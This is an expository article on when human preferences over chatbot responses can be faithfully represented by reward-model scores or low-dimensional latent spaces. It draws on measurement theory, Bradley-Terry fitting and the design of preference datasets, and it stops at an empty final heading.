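# When human preferences over AI behaviour can be faithfully represented in a low-dimensional space

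## Representation theorems and learned reward models

Developers tune AI chatbots partly on human judgement, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices, a separate model, the reward model, learns to score each response to a prompt with a single number. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Some systems instead use a handful of coordinates, and assign them to people as well as to responses. Both approaches represent many irregular likes and dislikes as points in a low-dimensional space, called a latent space.

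Measurement theory is the mathematical study of when numbers can represent things that are not numbers, such as the lengths of rods or the loudness of tones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* takes the theory's key question from an 1887 essay by Hermann von Helmholtz. The theory's main results come in pairs. A representation theorem states that numbers or vectors of a given form can represent any preference relation that meets certain axioms. A uniqueness theorem specifies how far those numbers or vectors can be changed and still represent the same preferences.

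*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumptions RLHF inherited, including the premise that any preference can be quantified and measured. Measurement theory is much stricter, because it sets conditions for measurement that data can contradict. Philosophers still disagree about how to interpret the theory, and Rizza (2025) objects that recent assessments have cut it off from the scientific work that motivated it, but this dispute doesn't affect the validity of the theorems.

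### Four responses to one question

A user asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the chatbot could give any of four responses. *Direct* gives a short, plain answer with a reason. *Cautious* gives much the same information at greater length, with warnings about withdrawal and relapse. *Referral* is a single line telling the user not to stop before speaking to the prescriber. *Question* asks which medicine it is and why the user wants to stop.

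Suppose that annotators, the people who do the comparing, judge each of the six pairs 90 times. The figures are invented, and unusually tidy.

| Pair | Wins for the first response, out of 90 | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Question over Cautious | 60 | 2 to 1 |
| Cautious over Direct | 60 | 2 to 1 |
| Direct over Referral | 60 | 2 to 1 |
| Question over Direct | 72 | 4 to 1 |
| Cautious over Referral | 72 | 4 to 1 |
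| Question over Referral | 80 | 8 to 1 |

### From a relation to numbers

In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) start from a relational system, which is a set of things together with one or more relations among them. A relation may hold between two things, as "was born before" does for people, or among four, as when a listener judges that the difference in pitch between one pair of sounds is no greater than the difference between another pair. In the medicine example, the set contains the four responses, and the simplest relation on it is "at least as good as", which one can read from the majority in each row of the table.

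Measuring then means finding a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism. This is a rule *f* that gives each thing a number, so that the relation holds between two things exactly when a chosen numerical relation holds between their numbers. For preferences the requirement is

*a* is at least as good as *b* if and only if *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*).

The "only if" matters as much as the "if" because it lets someone who has only the numbers infer the preferences. Suppes and Zinnes point out that one can always construct some numerical relation that matches a given finite system, so a match alone is of little use. A useful theorem establishes a match with a simple, familiar relation, such as "greater than" or a difference.

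A person's preferences must satisfy two axioms for such an *f* to exist. Completeness requires that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if *a* is at least as good as *b* and *b* is at least as good as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*. For a finite set, these axioms are also sufficient. To prove this, we can give each option a score equal to the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If *a* is at least as good as *b*, then by transitivity *a* is also at least as good as every option counted for *b*, so its score is no lower. If *a* is strictly better, its score is higher, because *a* is counted in its own score but not in *b*'s. In the example, Question scores 4, Cautious 3, Direct 2 and Referral 1.

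Infinite sets need one more condition. Luce and Narens (1981) give the standard result that an order-preserving score exists exactly when the options form a total order with a finite or countable dense subset, which is roughly a list of reference options fine enough to separate all the others. Written responses meet the density condition because all finite strings of text can be listed, so a score for chatbot responses exists whenever the preference is a total order. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a preference can come from a reward model if and only if it is transitive.

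Options with more structure allow more specific representations of preferences. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) takes whole language models as the options, each described by the probability π(*y*|*x*) that it gives response *y* to prompt *x*. A preference among such models satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity (no sudden jumps in preference as the probabilities shift slightly) and an independence axiom for mixtures if and only if it can be represented by the sum of π(*y*|*x*)*r*(*x*,*y*) over all prompts and responses, for some reward *r*. The proof treats prompts as economists treat uncertain states of the world and applies a known theorem about bets. This representation is more specific than "some number for each option", but it requires two further axioms, continuity and independence.

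### What the numbers are unique up to

The counts 4, 3, 2 and 1 are one of infinitely many sets of scores that put the four responses in the same order. Another is 900, 7, 2 and −5. Applying any strictly increasing function to an order-preserving score gives another, and a strictly increasing function relates any two such scores. The counts are therefore "unique up to" a strictly increasing function. Such a function is an admissible transformation, meaning it changes the scores but not the preferences they represent.

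The numbers we assign to lengths are much more constrained, because we can lay rods end to end as well as order them. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, require a measure of length to give longer rods larger numbers, and to give two rods laid end to end the sum of their separate numbers. Stretching the scale unevenly would violate the second requirement. We can therefore choose only the unit, so any two measures of length differ by a positive factor. Narens and Luce (1986) report the usual summary, that the measurement is "unique once a unit has been selected". For example, a 2-metre rod is twice as long as a 1-metre rod whether we measure them in metres or inches.

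The unit and the zero of an ordinary temperature scale are both arbitrary. *Measurement in Science* gives the standard warning that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6 rather than 2. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from 30 to 60 °C is three times the step from 20 to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the steps are 54 and 18 degrees, again three to one.

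These cases are among the scale types that the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced in 1946, each with its own class of admissible transformations. Suppes and Zinnes add the difference scale, which is required for most reward models.

| Scale | Admissible transformations of a score *x* | Example | What survives every transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | which is greater |
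| Interval | *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | temperature in Celsius | ratios of differences |
| Difference | *x* + *b* | Bradley-Terry scores | the differences themselves |
| Ratio | *ax*, with *a* positive | length | ratios |

Nobody can tell a scale's type from its numbers alone. Suppes and Zinnes hold that one also needs to know the relation among the things being measured and the numerical relation that mirrors it, and that changing either may change the scale type. Reward scores given to six decimal places might therefore represent only an order.

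### Two kinds of axiom

Some of the axioms in a representation theorem are necessary, meaning that the representation implies them. For example, if *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) and *f*(*b*) ≥ *f*(*c*), then *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*c*), so any preference that *f* represents must be transitive. Luce and Suppes list several more necessary axioms for length, including that the order in which two rods are joined doesn't affect their combined length, and that adding the same rod to each of two others doesn't change which is longer.

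A structural axiom requires only that the set of options be rich enough for the proof to work. One example for length is solvability, which requires that whenever one rod is longer than another, the set contains a third rod that can be added to the shorter one with the combined length still less than that of the longer one. A box holding just a 3-metre rod and a 2-metre rod fails this because it contains nothing shorter than a metre. Both rods still have lengths, so the failure reflects only the limited selection of rods in the box.

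When a necessary axiom fails, no representation of that form exists, and neither more data nor a larger model will produce one. The developer has to change the form or give up the feature it was meant to provide. When a structural axiom fails, a representation may well exist, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, and the preferences often determine its numbers less precisely than it appears.

An example from Suppes and Zinnes shows how loosely comparisons of quality gaps can constrain the scores. Suppose people could say, for any two pairs of responses, which pair lies further apart in quality, and the scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 for Referral, Direct, Cautious and Question matched all their answers. The scores 1, 2, 5 and 15 would match them too. The gap between Question and Cautious is twice the gap between Cautious and Direct in the first set, but more than three times as large in the second.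 This ambiguity comes from having only four responses, not from the preferences themselves. Adding responses of intermediate quality to the comparisons would narrow the range of scores that fit.

The theorem about order is convenient for text because it has no structural axiom that a set of written responses could fail, so testing completeness and transitivity tests all of its assumptions. Theorems that establish more than order usually also assume that the set of options is rich in some way.

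### How a reward model gets its numbers

A reward model begins at the other end, with the numerical form. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write it as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(φ(*x*, *y*)).

The encoder φ, normally a pretrained language model, maps prompt *x* and response *y* to a vector, and the head *g* maps that vector to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives code for the standard design, in which the vector is the language model's internal state at the last token of the response and the head is a single linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

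A rule then has to connect rewards to choices. Lambert reports that most preference tuning uses the Bradley-Terry model, under which the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference of their scores:

P(*y* beats *y*′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*,*y*) − *r*(*x*,*y*′))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, gives two thirds. Training adjusts the encoder and the head together to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all comparisons, the average of

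−log P(chosen response beats rejected response).

For a pair considered alone, the best reward gap is the log-odds of the observed choices, which is 0.69 when annotators prefer one response two times in three. At that gap, a correct prediction has a loss of 0.41 and a wrong one has a loss of 1.10. Widening the gap would add more loss on the comparison that went the other way than it would remove from the other two, and narrowing it would add more loss on those two than it would remove from the third.

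With Referral set at 0 and scores of 0.69 for Direct, 1.39 for Cautious and 2.08 for Question, the formula returns all six win rates in the table above exactly. This works only because the odds multiply along the chain, so 2 to 1 followed by 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1. Suppes and Zinnes prove that Bradley-Terry scores exist if and only if the win rates obey this product rule.

The same chapter establishes that the scores lie on a difference scale. Adding 10 to all four scores changes no prediction, since only differences enter the formula. Doubling them does change predictions, because a gap of 0.69 becomes 1.39 and the predicted win rate rises from two thirds to four fifths. Storing e^*r* instead of *r* gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, which lie on a ratio scale. Suppes and Zinnes see no objective reason to choose between such forms except ease of calculation. A developer can't conclude from scores of 2.08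 and 0.69 that Question is "three times as good" as Direct, because that ratio depends on where the zero was placed. The four-to-one ratio between their exponentials is meaningful because it equals the predicted odds that Question beats Direct.

### The fit returns numbers regardless

This procedure does not check any axiom. Suppose instead that Direct beats Cautious in 60 of 90 comparisons, Cautious beats Referral in 60 of 90, and Referral beats Direct in 60 of 90. These preferences form a cycle, so no scores can rank the three consistently with them. The three score differences around the cycle must sum to zero, but the observed log-odds sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08. Dong and colleagues use the same win rates in their opening example.

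When annotators' preferences among three responses form a cycle, training still gives each response a score. The loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, so the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair, with an average loss of 0.693 per comparison. A model with no restriction on its form would reach 0.637. The gap of 0.057 is the only sign of the cycle, and a developer who does not know the lower figure cannot see it. Annotators who tossed a coin every time would produce the same scores and the same loss, so neither result shows whether annotators have definite but cyclic preferences or no preference at all.

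A coarse encoder can make the same fault look like a failure to distinguish responses. If the encoder registers only whether a response is short, Direct and Referral share a vector and therefore a reward, whatever the head does. Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss of any reward model splits exactly into a part for distinctions that the encoder collapses and a part for comparisons that no single score can fit. With the coarse encoder, the whole 0.057 falls in the first part. Adding a second feature, whether the response contains a warning, makes all three responses distinct. The first part then drops to zero and the second rises to 0.057, so the better encoder leaves the total excess loss unchanged.

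In Suppes and Zinnes's terms, a kitchen scale is a pointer instrument because its readings have been checked against a proper measurement of mass. They noted that psychology was full of "pseudopointer" instruments, tests and questionnaires whose readings nobody has tied to any established measurement. Reward models are in the same position. Suppes and Zinnes did not call such readings useless, and reward models plainly help to produce better chatbots. But high accuracy in predicting choices is weaker evidence than a tested axiom, because a model can predict most pairs well and still have the wrong form for the rest.

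### Faithful to what

A representation is faithful if one can correctly recover from it every feature of the preferences that its designer meant to preserve. The designer therefore has to choose those features first. Four features come up often.

Faithfulness to order is the least demanding kind. The counts 4, 3, 2 and 1 preserve the order of the medicine responses but not the strength of the preferences, meaning how lopsided the choices are. With these counts as scores, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that Question beats Cautious 73 per cent of the time and Referral 95 per cent of the time. The actual figures are 67 and 89 per cent.

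Trade-offs are rates of exchange between attributes, such as how much added warning would make up for a given loss of plainness. The four scores don't contain these rates, even when they predict every win rate correctly, because the responses differ in several respects at once.

Differences between people are the easiest information to lose when each response gets a single score. Suppose 45 of 90 annotators always choose Direct over Cautious and the other 45 always choose Cautious. The two responses then get equal scores, which matches the pooled choices but misrepresents every annotator's preference.

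A reward model may not need to represent human preferences faithfully in every respect. Lambert and colleagues use the term "reward model" because the model serves as a target for optimisation rather than as an accurate picture of human values, and a target may only need to push the system in the right direction. How faithful it must be depends on its use. A system that generates several responses and shows the highest-scoring one needs only the order of the scores to be right. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward across many outputs, and that average depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model that gets only the order right can steer a chatbot towards the wrong mix of responses. A system that adapts to its users needs a reward model that captures where their preferences differ.

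## Deciding what the latent space must preserve and what data can show it

Most axioms concern patterns across several judgements, such as comparisons of all three pairs among three options, or many people's judgements of the same pair. If nobody collected those judgements, no later analysis can recover the pattern. A developer therefore has to decide what the model should preserve before collecting comparisons.

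### Choices that come before fitting

The model may represent one person or a pool of people. A developer could summarise a pool by averaging its members' individual rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that when people differ, a developer cannot recover this average from anonymous votes. Estimating it requires several votes from each person and a record of who cast them.

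If the model covers more than one prompt, the zero point of its Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, because annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. Applying a single cutoff to every prompt, such as "never send a response that scores below 1", therefore requires other data, for instance comparisons across prompts.

The model can use average reward to compare whole chatbots only if human preferences satisfy mixture independence. This means that a preference between two options does not change when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. Votes on single responses cannot test this, so annotators would have to compare batches of responses.

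Finally, the developer may need to know only how a person ranks the responses, or also how strongly they prefer one to another. The ranking is easier to learn. *Preference Identification* (2018) gives conditions under which finitely many choices reveal a person's preference to any desired precision, and shows that a utility function, which represents the preference as numerical scores, is harder to identify.

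### Five latent forms

A latent form is the rule that turns coordinates into a predicted preference. These are the main ones, for two responses *a* and *b*.

| Form | Rule for preferring *a* to *b* | What must be true of the preferences | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) is positive | all responses fall in one order; if gaps matter, they fix the win rates | completeness and transitivity; the product rule for gaps |
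| Weighted sum of attributes | the weighted total is higher for *a* | a gain in one attribute is worth the same whatever the others are | attribute independence |
| Distance to an ideal point | *a* lies closer to the person's ideal point | each person has a favourite spot and likes responses less the further they lie from it | single-peakedness: of three responses along a line, the middle one is nobody's least favourite |
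| Skew-symmetric embedding | a pairwise score *s*(*a*,*b*), equal to −*s*(*b*,*a*), is positive | swapping the responses reverses the prediction; cycles are allowed | whether the vote depends on which response comes first |
| Several scores with no weights | *a* is at least as high on every score and higher on one | some pairs have no better response and are not ties either | transitivity, without completeness |

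Even an ordinary preference can fit one form and not another. If a user likes answers of medium length, an ideal point on length can represent that, but a weighted sum with length as its only attribute can't, because it must rank either the longest or the shortest answer best. If the user can't say how much safety would make up for a loss of plainness, it may be more accurate to keep several scores with no weights, although such a model often can't rank two responses.

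### Why a count of dimensions depends on the form

A claim that human preferences are "three-dimensional" has no definite meaning until the form of the representation is specified. If only order matters, one dimension is enough for any complete and transitive preference over written responses, even one that depends on forty attributes in a complicated way. The counting score that proves this for a finite set also works for an infinite list if the *n*th response adds 1/2^*n* to the count instead of 1, which keeps the total finite.

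The number of dimensions means even less when any encoding is allowed. Suppose a response has a plainness of 0.49 and a safety of 0.99. Interleaving the digits gives 0.4999, and anyone who knows the method can recover both values. Frongillo and Kash (2015) make the same point about statistical prediction in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*. They ask how many numbers a model must predict to recover some property of a distribution, such as its variance. Without restrictions, one is always enough, because a single real number can encode the entire distribution. When each predicted quantity must satisfy a simple linear condition, the variance needs exactly two.

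The packed number is a poor coordinate because nearby values can represent very different levels of safety. A plainness of 0.50 and a safety of 0.00 become 0.5000, while a plainness of 0.49 and a safety of 0.99 become 0.4999. Differences and distances between packed numbers are therefore useless for predicting preferences, which is why fixing one of those rules gives the number of dimensions some meaning.

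Even sensible forms give different counts. Let *a* be the length of a response and *u* a person's ideal length. The person's score for the response is

−(*a* − *u*)² = −*a*² + 2*ua* − *u*².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison and leaves a weighted sum of two attributes, *a*² and *a*. Preferences that need only one dimension when expressed as distances therefore need two when expressed as weighted sums. *One for All* (2022) uses this rewriting to turn the search for many people's ideal points into a set of linear equations.

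The number of dimensions also depends on whether one counts the inputs to a reward head or its output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the size of the vector that various language models pass to a reward head, including 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. The head produces one score in both cases.

### Designing the comparisons

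The data must include repeated judgements of the same pair, because the product rule can't be tested without a win rate. But a win rate alone is ambiguous. Suppose 60 per cent of votes favour Direct over Cautious. This could mean that 60 in every 100 annotators firmly prefer Direct and 40 firmly prefer Cautious, or that all of them waver and lean slightly towards Direct. It could also mean that 20 firmly prefer Direct and the other 80 have no preference but toss a coin because they must choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases.

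Asking annotators the same question twice separates persistent disagreement between people from wavering by individuals. Saravanan and colleagues code the two possible votes as +1 and −1, take each person's average vote, and measure persistent disagreement by the variance of those averages across people. Half of that variance equals the rate at which two different annotators disagree minus the rate at which annotators disagree with their own earlier answer. If those rates are 50 and 20 per cent, persistent disagreement is 0.6, where 0 means that everyone has the same leaning and 1 means an even split between two firm camps. The formula assumes that a person's two answers are related only through that person's leaning. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it will look firmer than they are, so the two askings should be well apart in time.

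Letting annotators answer "cannot compare" makes it possible to test completeness, the axiom that a person either prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. Forced choice makes every pair look comparable. "Cannot compare" should be a separate answer from "equally good", because completeness allows indifference but not incomparability. Saravanan and colleagues treat ties, refusals and incomparability as one category, which is enough to identify annotators who choose arbitrarily but not to test the axiom. In their simulations, they needed both repeated comparisons and abstentions to distinguish reliably between pools of annotators that called for averaging out noise, personalising, or asking further questions. The simulated data followed the theory's assumptions, so real annotators could be harder to sort.

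In a closed triple, annotators judge all three pairs among three responses. The directions of the majorities show whether the preferences are transitive, and their sizes show whether they satisfy the product rule. Suppose Question beats Cautious, Cautious beats Direct and Question beats Direct, all by 2 to 1. These preferences are transitive but violate the product rule, which requires Question to beat Direct by 4 to 1. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) likewise points out that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

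Comparisons can link all the responses without testing whether the scores fit. For the four medicine responses, a chain of three pairs gives each response a score and always fits perfectly, so the other three pairs are needed to test the fit. With *n* responses, *n* − 1 pairs set the scores and the remaining (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 can test them.

Links between responses help prediction. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove an upper bound on the error in learned score gaps that shrinks as the comparisons become better connected. They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. Models trained on the two least connected datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, were 74 and 75 per cent accurate, compared with 78 per cent for SHP and 82 per cent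 for UltraFeedback. However, a well-connected set of comparisons may have very few closed triples.

Asking people to pick a favourite from three responses tests whether adding a third response changes the odds between the other two. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to choices among more than two responses requires those odds to stay the same. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that three-way choices can also reveal how people's weights vary, which one two-way choice per person cannot do.

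Testing attribute independence requires crossing the attribute levels. The four medicine responses differ in too many ways at once for this test. One could instead write the same answer four times, in plain and technical wording, each with and without a warning. If annotators prefer plain wording when there is a warning and technical wording when there isn't, attribute independence fails and the weighted sum can't represent their preferences. Testing solvability requires finer steps, with enough versions of the wording that one of them exactly makes up for a missing warning.

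Each person also has to judge enough pairs. Pooled votes can form a cycle even when every individual has a consistent order, so a test of individual transitivity requires the same person to judge all three pairs of a triple. Locating people in a space takes more comparisons. *One for All* counts the unknowns when people share one way of measuring distance but have their own ideal points. With two coordinates and 100 people, there are 203 unknowns, three for the shared distance and two for each person. Because each person adds two unknowns, everyone must answer at least two comparisons, even if they report the exact size of each preference. Votes give only the direction of a preference, so many more are needed.

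### What public datasets contain

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons from human annotators. Each prompt has responses from only two models, so the data can't be used to test whether preferences among responses to the same prompt are transitive. Three to five people judged each pair, but the final label averages only the three judgements that agree most, and the dataset excludes pairs on which even those three differ widely. This helps produce clean training labels but removes much of the evidence about disagreement. The dataset also excludes any pair that an annotator marked "Neither response is valid", which means that both responses are bad, not that they are incomparable. The mean preference is −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so there is little sign that annotators favour a response because of its position.

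HelpSteer2 at first included only mean scores from five annotators, but a later release added the individual annotations (*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, 2025). Human preference datasets rarely let annotators declare indifference, because it seems to carry no useful information about the two responses being compared (*AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, 2025).

Infinity-Chat, the dataset introduced in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), has far more repetition, with 25 judgements on each of ten response pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts. Its use for testing transitivity depends on how the pairs were chosen. Ten pairs could cover every pairing of five responses, which would give ten triples with all three pairs judged, or they could use twenty different responses, which would give none.

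*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic design with four outputs per prompt and five raters, checks whether the majority preferences contain a cycle. Its agreement measure treats each rater's judgements as an ordering of the four outputs. An ordering cannot contain a cycle, so the check tests only the pooled preferences, not those of individual raters.

Even a large dataset may be unable to show whether human preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million preferences between answers to 300,000 questions. Much of its source material comes from SHP-2, where a forum comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Preferences inferred from scores can never form a cycle, because scores rank the comments in a single order. The paper does report cycles in 4.7 to 15.3 per cent of cases, but only for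 language models acting as judges.

The cyclic data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), which tests a skew-symmetric embedding, has the opposite problem. The paper builds its cycles from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example comparing the first pair on honesty and the second on helpfulness. The data can show that a model can represent a cycle, but not that people's preferences contain any.

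### How many votes a pair needs

Many comparisons receive only one vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dataset in which a single labeller judged all but a small subset of pairs. One vote is consistent with almost any win rate, so it cannot test the product rule or distinguish a majority from chance.

Closing the triples doesn't help much if each pair still has only one vote. In the medicine table, the win rates for Question, Cautious and Direct obey the product rule exactly, yet three single votes will form a cycle 18 per cent of the time. The figure is 25 per cent if annotators choose at random, and 33 per cent if their preferences do form a cycle, with odds of 2 to 1 on each pair. One observed cycle is therefore very weak evidence that preferences are cyclic. Cycle rates over thousands of triples are more informative, but they mix triples of different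 kinds and cannot identify which ones are cyclic.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a response that truly wins 60 per cent of the time is preferred at all. The usual standard is a one-sided test with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference. The normal approximation gives the number of votes as

*n* = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.1)² ≈ 153.

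The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements. A single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5 under an even split and 0.49 under a 60 per cent preference, and the difference to detect is 0.1. The test rejects an even split if at least about 57 per cent of the 153 votes favour the response.

The number of votes needed falls quickly as the preference gets stronger. Detecting a two-thirds majority takes only 54 votes, so the 90 per pair in the medicine example are enough, but detecting a 55 per cent preference takes more than 600. With Infinity-Chat's 25 votes, the same test would detect a 60 per cent preference only about 15 per cent of the time. With three votes it can never detect a preference, because all three would favour the chosen response by chance one time in eight. The calculation also assumes independent votes, so 150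 votes from ten people voting fifteen times each provide less evidence than 150 votes from different people.

Establishing a cycle requires a clear majority on all three pairs. With 153 votes per pair, the chance of detecting a 60 per cent preference is 80 per cent for one pair but only 51 per cent (0.8³) for all three. Raising the chance for all three to 80 per cent takes about 237 votes per pair, or 711 in total. Failing to find a cycle is not evidence of transitivity, since there may have been too few votes. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the usual test and presumes that majority preferences are intransitive until the votes show otherwise. His simulations use 100 to 900 votes per pair.

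Collecting this many votes per pair would be too expensive for a whole training set. At 153 votes per pair, the six pairs among four responses would take 918 votes for one prompt, so the roughly 121,000 judgements behind HelpSteer3-Preference's final labels would cover about 130 prompts. It is more practical to collect ordinary votes on most pairs and dense data on a small subset, which is the design Saravanan and colleagues have in mind for their repeats. The developer should draw that subset from the prompts on which the model will be used, because an axiom that holds for medical questions may fail for poems.

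## Testing whether preferences can be put in order

At minimum, a reward model assumes that the responses to a prompt can be ranked in a single order. For any countable set of options, meaning one whose members can be listed, a score that preserves the order of preference exists exactly when the preference is complete and transitive. This score is unique up to a strictly increasing function.

Sets of options too large to list need an extra condition, which the economist Gerard Debreu studied in the 1950s. There must be a countable collection of reference options such that, whenever *a* is strictly better than *b*, some reference option *z* is no better than *a* and no worse than *b*. On the number line, the fractions form such a collection. Preferences that give one continuous attribute strict priority over another fail the condition, although they are complete and transitive.

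A latent space has uncountably many points. A reward head computes a continuous function of them, so a tiny change in the vector can't make the score jump. Debreu showed that a complete and transitive preference over such vectors can be represented by a continuous score if the preference itself has no jumps.

### When a person cannot compare two responses

Suppose an annotator has no preference between Direct, the short plain answer about stopping a medicine, and Referral, the single line that sends the user back to the prescriber. The annotator may find them equally good, or may be unable to weigh plainness against safety. The small-improvement test, which philosophers use to argue that some options are incomparable, can distinguish these cases. The tester writes a slightly clearer version of Direct, called Direct 2, and checks that the annotator prefers it to Direct. If the annotator found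 Direct and Referral equally good, they would also have to prefer Direct 2 to Referral. An annotator who has no preference between Direct 2 and Referral therefore did not find Direct and Referral equally good.

An annotator who misses small differences in quality could give the same answers. For example, quality might lie on a single scale, with Direct at 0, Referral at 0.5 and Direct 2 at 1.2, and the annotator might notice only gaps larger than 1. The annotator would then prefer Direct 2 to Direct but not to Referral. A second improvement, Direct 3, can test this explanation. If the annotator prefers Direct 3 to Direct 2, Direct 3 must lie more than 2 above Direct. Referral lies at most 1 above Direct, since the annotator has no preference between them, so the annotator should notice that Direct 3 is better than Referral. If the annotator still has no preference between Direct 3 and Referral,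 no single scale with a fixed threshold can explain the answers.

*Extracting preference relations from data* points out that when people must pick one option from every pair, the recorded preferences are complete by construction. This hides cases where an annotator cannot compare two responses. The annotator has to pick arbitrarily, so repeated votes come out near 50 per cent, just as they would for a tie.

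Fitting scores to such votes makes the problem worse. Suppose annotators choose Direct 2 over Direct 90 per cent of the time, but split evenly whenever Referral is one of the two options. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts Referral's score halfway between the other two, 0.58 from each. The fit predicts that Direct 2 beats Referral, and Referral beats Direct, 64 per cent of the time, though no annotator has either preference. It also predicts that Direct 2 beats Direct only 76 per cent of the time, instead of 90.

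Arbitrary picks also look like failures of transitivity. With these win rates, single votes on the three pairs form a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as if the annotators tossed a coin for every pair. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) warn that a forced-choice experiment tests whether people have a strict order with no ties or gaps, which is a stricter condition than transitivity. Five options have 120 such orders, and more than a thousand times as many transitive relations. A developer should therefore look for incomparable pairs before interpreting any cycles.

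Judges may not declare a tie even when they have the option. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four language models compare answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. The models declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of comparisons, but when they rated the answers one at a time, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. The judges were all models, so these figures don't show how often people would declare a tie.

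### Representing incomparability with several scores

A set of scores can represent some preferences that a single score cannot. Under the definition in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), *a* is at least as good as *b* if and only if every score in the set is at least as high for *a* as for *b*. If one score is higher for *a* and another is higher for *b*, the pair is incomparable.

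Preferences then no longer need to be complete, but they must still be transitive. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) cites a result of Özgür Evren and Efe Ok that every transitive preference has a representation of this kind, provided each option counts as at least as good as itself. A short proof uses one score for each option *z*, which is 1 for every option at least as good as *z* and 0 for every other option. If *a* is at least as good as *b*, then by transitivity *a* gets a 1 on every score where *b* does. If *a* is not at least as good as *b*, the score for *b* is 1 at *b* and 0 at *a*.

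The same approach extends to preferences among probability mixtures, where each score becomes an expected value. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok worked out the conditions for this, and *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) builds on their work. It represents an incomplete preference as a set of complete ones, with one response ranked above another only when none of them disagrees.

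The proof above uses as many scores as there are options, so it doesn't show that a few scores are enough. Ok and others have studied when a finite number of scores is enough for an infinite set of options. For a finite set, the smallest number that works is called the order dimension, and it can be surprisingly high. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced the concept in 1941.

The standard example translates easily into chatbot responses. Suppose a question has *n* points to cover, where *n* is at least 3. Each point has a short response that covers only that point and a long response that covers all the others, which gives 2*n* responses. Suppose also that a user prefers one response to another exactly when it covers everything the other does and more. The long response that omits point 1 then beats every short response except the one that covers point 1, with which it is incomparable.

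Representing these preferences takes *n* scores. Some score must put short 1 above long 1, since otherwise long 1 would count as at least as good. Suppose the same score also put short 2 above long 2. Long 1 covers point 2, so it must score at least as high as short 2, and long 2 covers point 1, so it must score at least as high as short 1. Together these require

short 1 > long 1 ≥ short 2 > long 2 ≥ short 1,

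which is impossible. Each of the *n* incomparable pairs therefore needs a score of its own. One score per point, recording whether the response covers it, is also enough. A question with ten points gives twenty responses that need ten scores, and a developer who fits three will either report preferences that the user doesn't have or miss some that the user does.

A single score can respect every preference the user has. Counting the points covered does so here, but it also ranks long 1 above short 1 by nine to one. *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations* (2020) makes the general point that a single score gives incomplete information about an incomplete preference. Someone who has only the counts cannot tell which differences in count reflect preferences and which are artefacts.

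Before adding scores, it is worth finding out why people cannot compare the responses. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces* notes that incomplete preferences may come from incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes or both. An annotator who doesn't know how dangerous it is to stop the medicine may be able to choose once told, but more facts won't help one who has no settled view of how much plainness matters.

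### Telling noise from cycles

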